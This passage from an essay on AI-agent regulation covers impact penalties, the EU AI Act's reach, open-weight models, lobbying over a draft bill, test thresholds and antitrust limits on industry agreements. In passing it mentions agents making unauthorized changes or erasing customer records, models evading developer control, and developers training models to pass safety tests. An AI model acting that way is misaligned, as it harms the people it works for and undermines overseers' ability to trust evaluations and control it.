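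The EU's duty of human oversight and one part of the SAFE AI Act come closer to a limit on impact. That part of the Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, make developers keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and stay within set limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would preserve people's role in one important field, so it would address gradual disempowerment more directly than a test for weapons does. But it would apply only to companies that build advanced models, so banks and auditing firms could still hand their own work to agents.

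### Rivals in other countries

Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little to outcompete one another. Governments then face the same choice as the two firms with impact penalties, and no higher authority can fine them for loosening their rules.

A government can still set conditions for selling in its market. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It also covers foreign operators when people in the EU use what their systems produce. Foreign developers that compete with European ones in the EU therefore face the same rules.

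Rules like these can also spread abroad if developers find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere. That could happen with an impact penalty that a developer trains into its model, because a second model is expensive to build and maintain. It probably wouldn't happen with a setting that operators can adjust, because a developer could fix *R* at 1 for European customers and leave it at 10 for everyone else.

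Controlling market access gives a government little power over a foreign factory that uses unconstrained agents internally to make ordinary goods more cheaply. It gives even less power over a foreign army, and the AI Act exempts purely military systems. Trade rules could in principle require exporters to show how they use agents, but customs officers can't check an agent's settings by inspecting a shipment.

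In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) respond to the worry about foreign rivals by arguing that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. The argument is about how quickly AI advances, so it gives no reason to expect Chinese operators to put stricter limits on the agents they already have.

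### Models that anyone can download

Operators could escape a law that bound only the developers of closed models by switching to an open-weight model. Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the law set closed models back by more than about three months, the operators it was meant to restrain would switch to open-weight ones.

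Lawmakers can avoid this problem by regulating operators too. A licensed accounting firm would have to follow the same rules whichever model it used, just as a broker has to check orders whichever customer sends them. Inspectors could examine the firm's logs and take away its license. They would have much more trouble finding someone who runs a modified model at home. That may not matter much for competition between firms, because a person in hiding can't easily win large customers, but it matters far more if a single unconstrained agent could cause a disaster.

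### Lobbying for weak rules

A company that profits from weak rules has more reason to lobby than a member of the public who would benefit only slightly from strict ones. Companies with a reputation for caution lobby too. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

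*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic replied that it had been advocating the same proposals since June and called them sensible. The draft's threshold is far too high for the harms that impact penalties usually address. An agent that erased a customer's records would fall far below it, and gradual disempowerment is neither imminent nor on the draft's list of dangers.

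The draft also lets developers pay the evaluators who check them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That prevents a developer from rewarding a favorable report. But such a payment resembles the flat fee in the model by Bova and colleagues, under which lax regulators earn more than thorough ones. Evaluators would need some other reason to invest in good tests, such as the threat of losing their registration when they miss a danger.

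Other groups want stricter rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. Businesses sometimes support common rules too. Nearly everyone who wrote to the SEC about the Market Access Rule, including brokers, supported its overall goal, although several wanted changes. Cautious brokers had a commercial reason to support it, since the rule protected them from rivals who skipped the checks. Developers that already restrict their agents could benefit from regulation in the same way.

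### Regulating without an agreed measure

Lawmakers can't set a meaningful maximum for *R* until people agree on how to measure impact, since operators could otherwise choose a measure that counts almost nothing as impact.

The SEC's Market Access Rule offers a partial solution, because it requires brokers to set "appropriate" credit limits, with controls "reasonably designed" to enforce them, rather than imposing a single limit on all of them. A law on agents could likewise require operators to block or confirm irreversible actions, keep backups and record what their agents do, with details that vary by industry. The drawback is uncertainty. Law360 describes the rule's standards as unclear and shifting, with brokers relying on an informal patchwork of guidance and on enforcement cases.

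Regulators could also set a passing score on a standard test. If they had allowed unauthorized changes in at most 10% of runs on the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 would have passed and DeepSeek V3.2 would have failed. But developers would train their models for the test, and a model that learned to leave calendars alone might still damage something the test didn't cover.

Taxing something easy to measure, such as computing power, could make the race less safe. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a higher price for everyone leads players to spend less on both performance and safety. The effect on the race depends on θ, the safety tax, which measures how much higher performance reduces safety. The race becomes safer only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. Otherwise, the loss of safety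 work outweighs the benefit of slower progress. If safety and performance improve equally quickly, θ must exceed 1, which means that doubling performance more than halves safety.

### Agreements between competitors

Competitors could also agree on limits without a law, but in the United States such an agreement might break antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

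Plaintiffs who accuse competitors of conspiring have to show that the competitors made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior isn't enough by itself, since each company may have decided independently. An AI company can therefore pause development after it sees a competitor pause. Antitrust law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

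A signed promise to cap *R* would be riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, ruling that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Courts tend to be more lenient toward shared technical standards that leave companies free to compete on everything else, so a shared test for destructive actions would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly.

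Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can avoid the antitrust risk by acting alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken toward them, but those steps do not bind its rivals.

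Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could enforce voluntary safety agreements, which would make companies' promises more credible. They add that such agreements leave out harm to outsiders, which a government can include in its targets.
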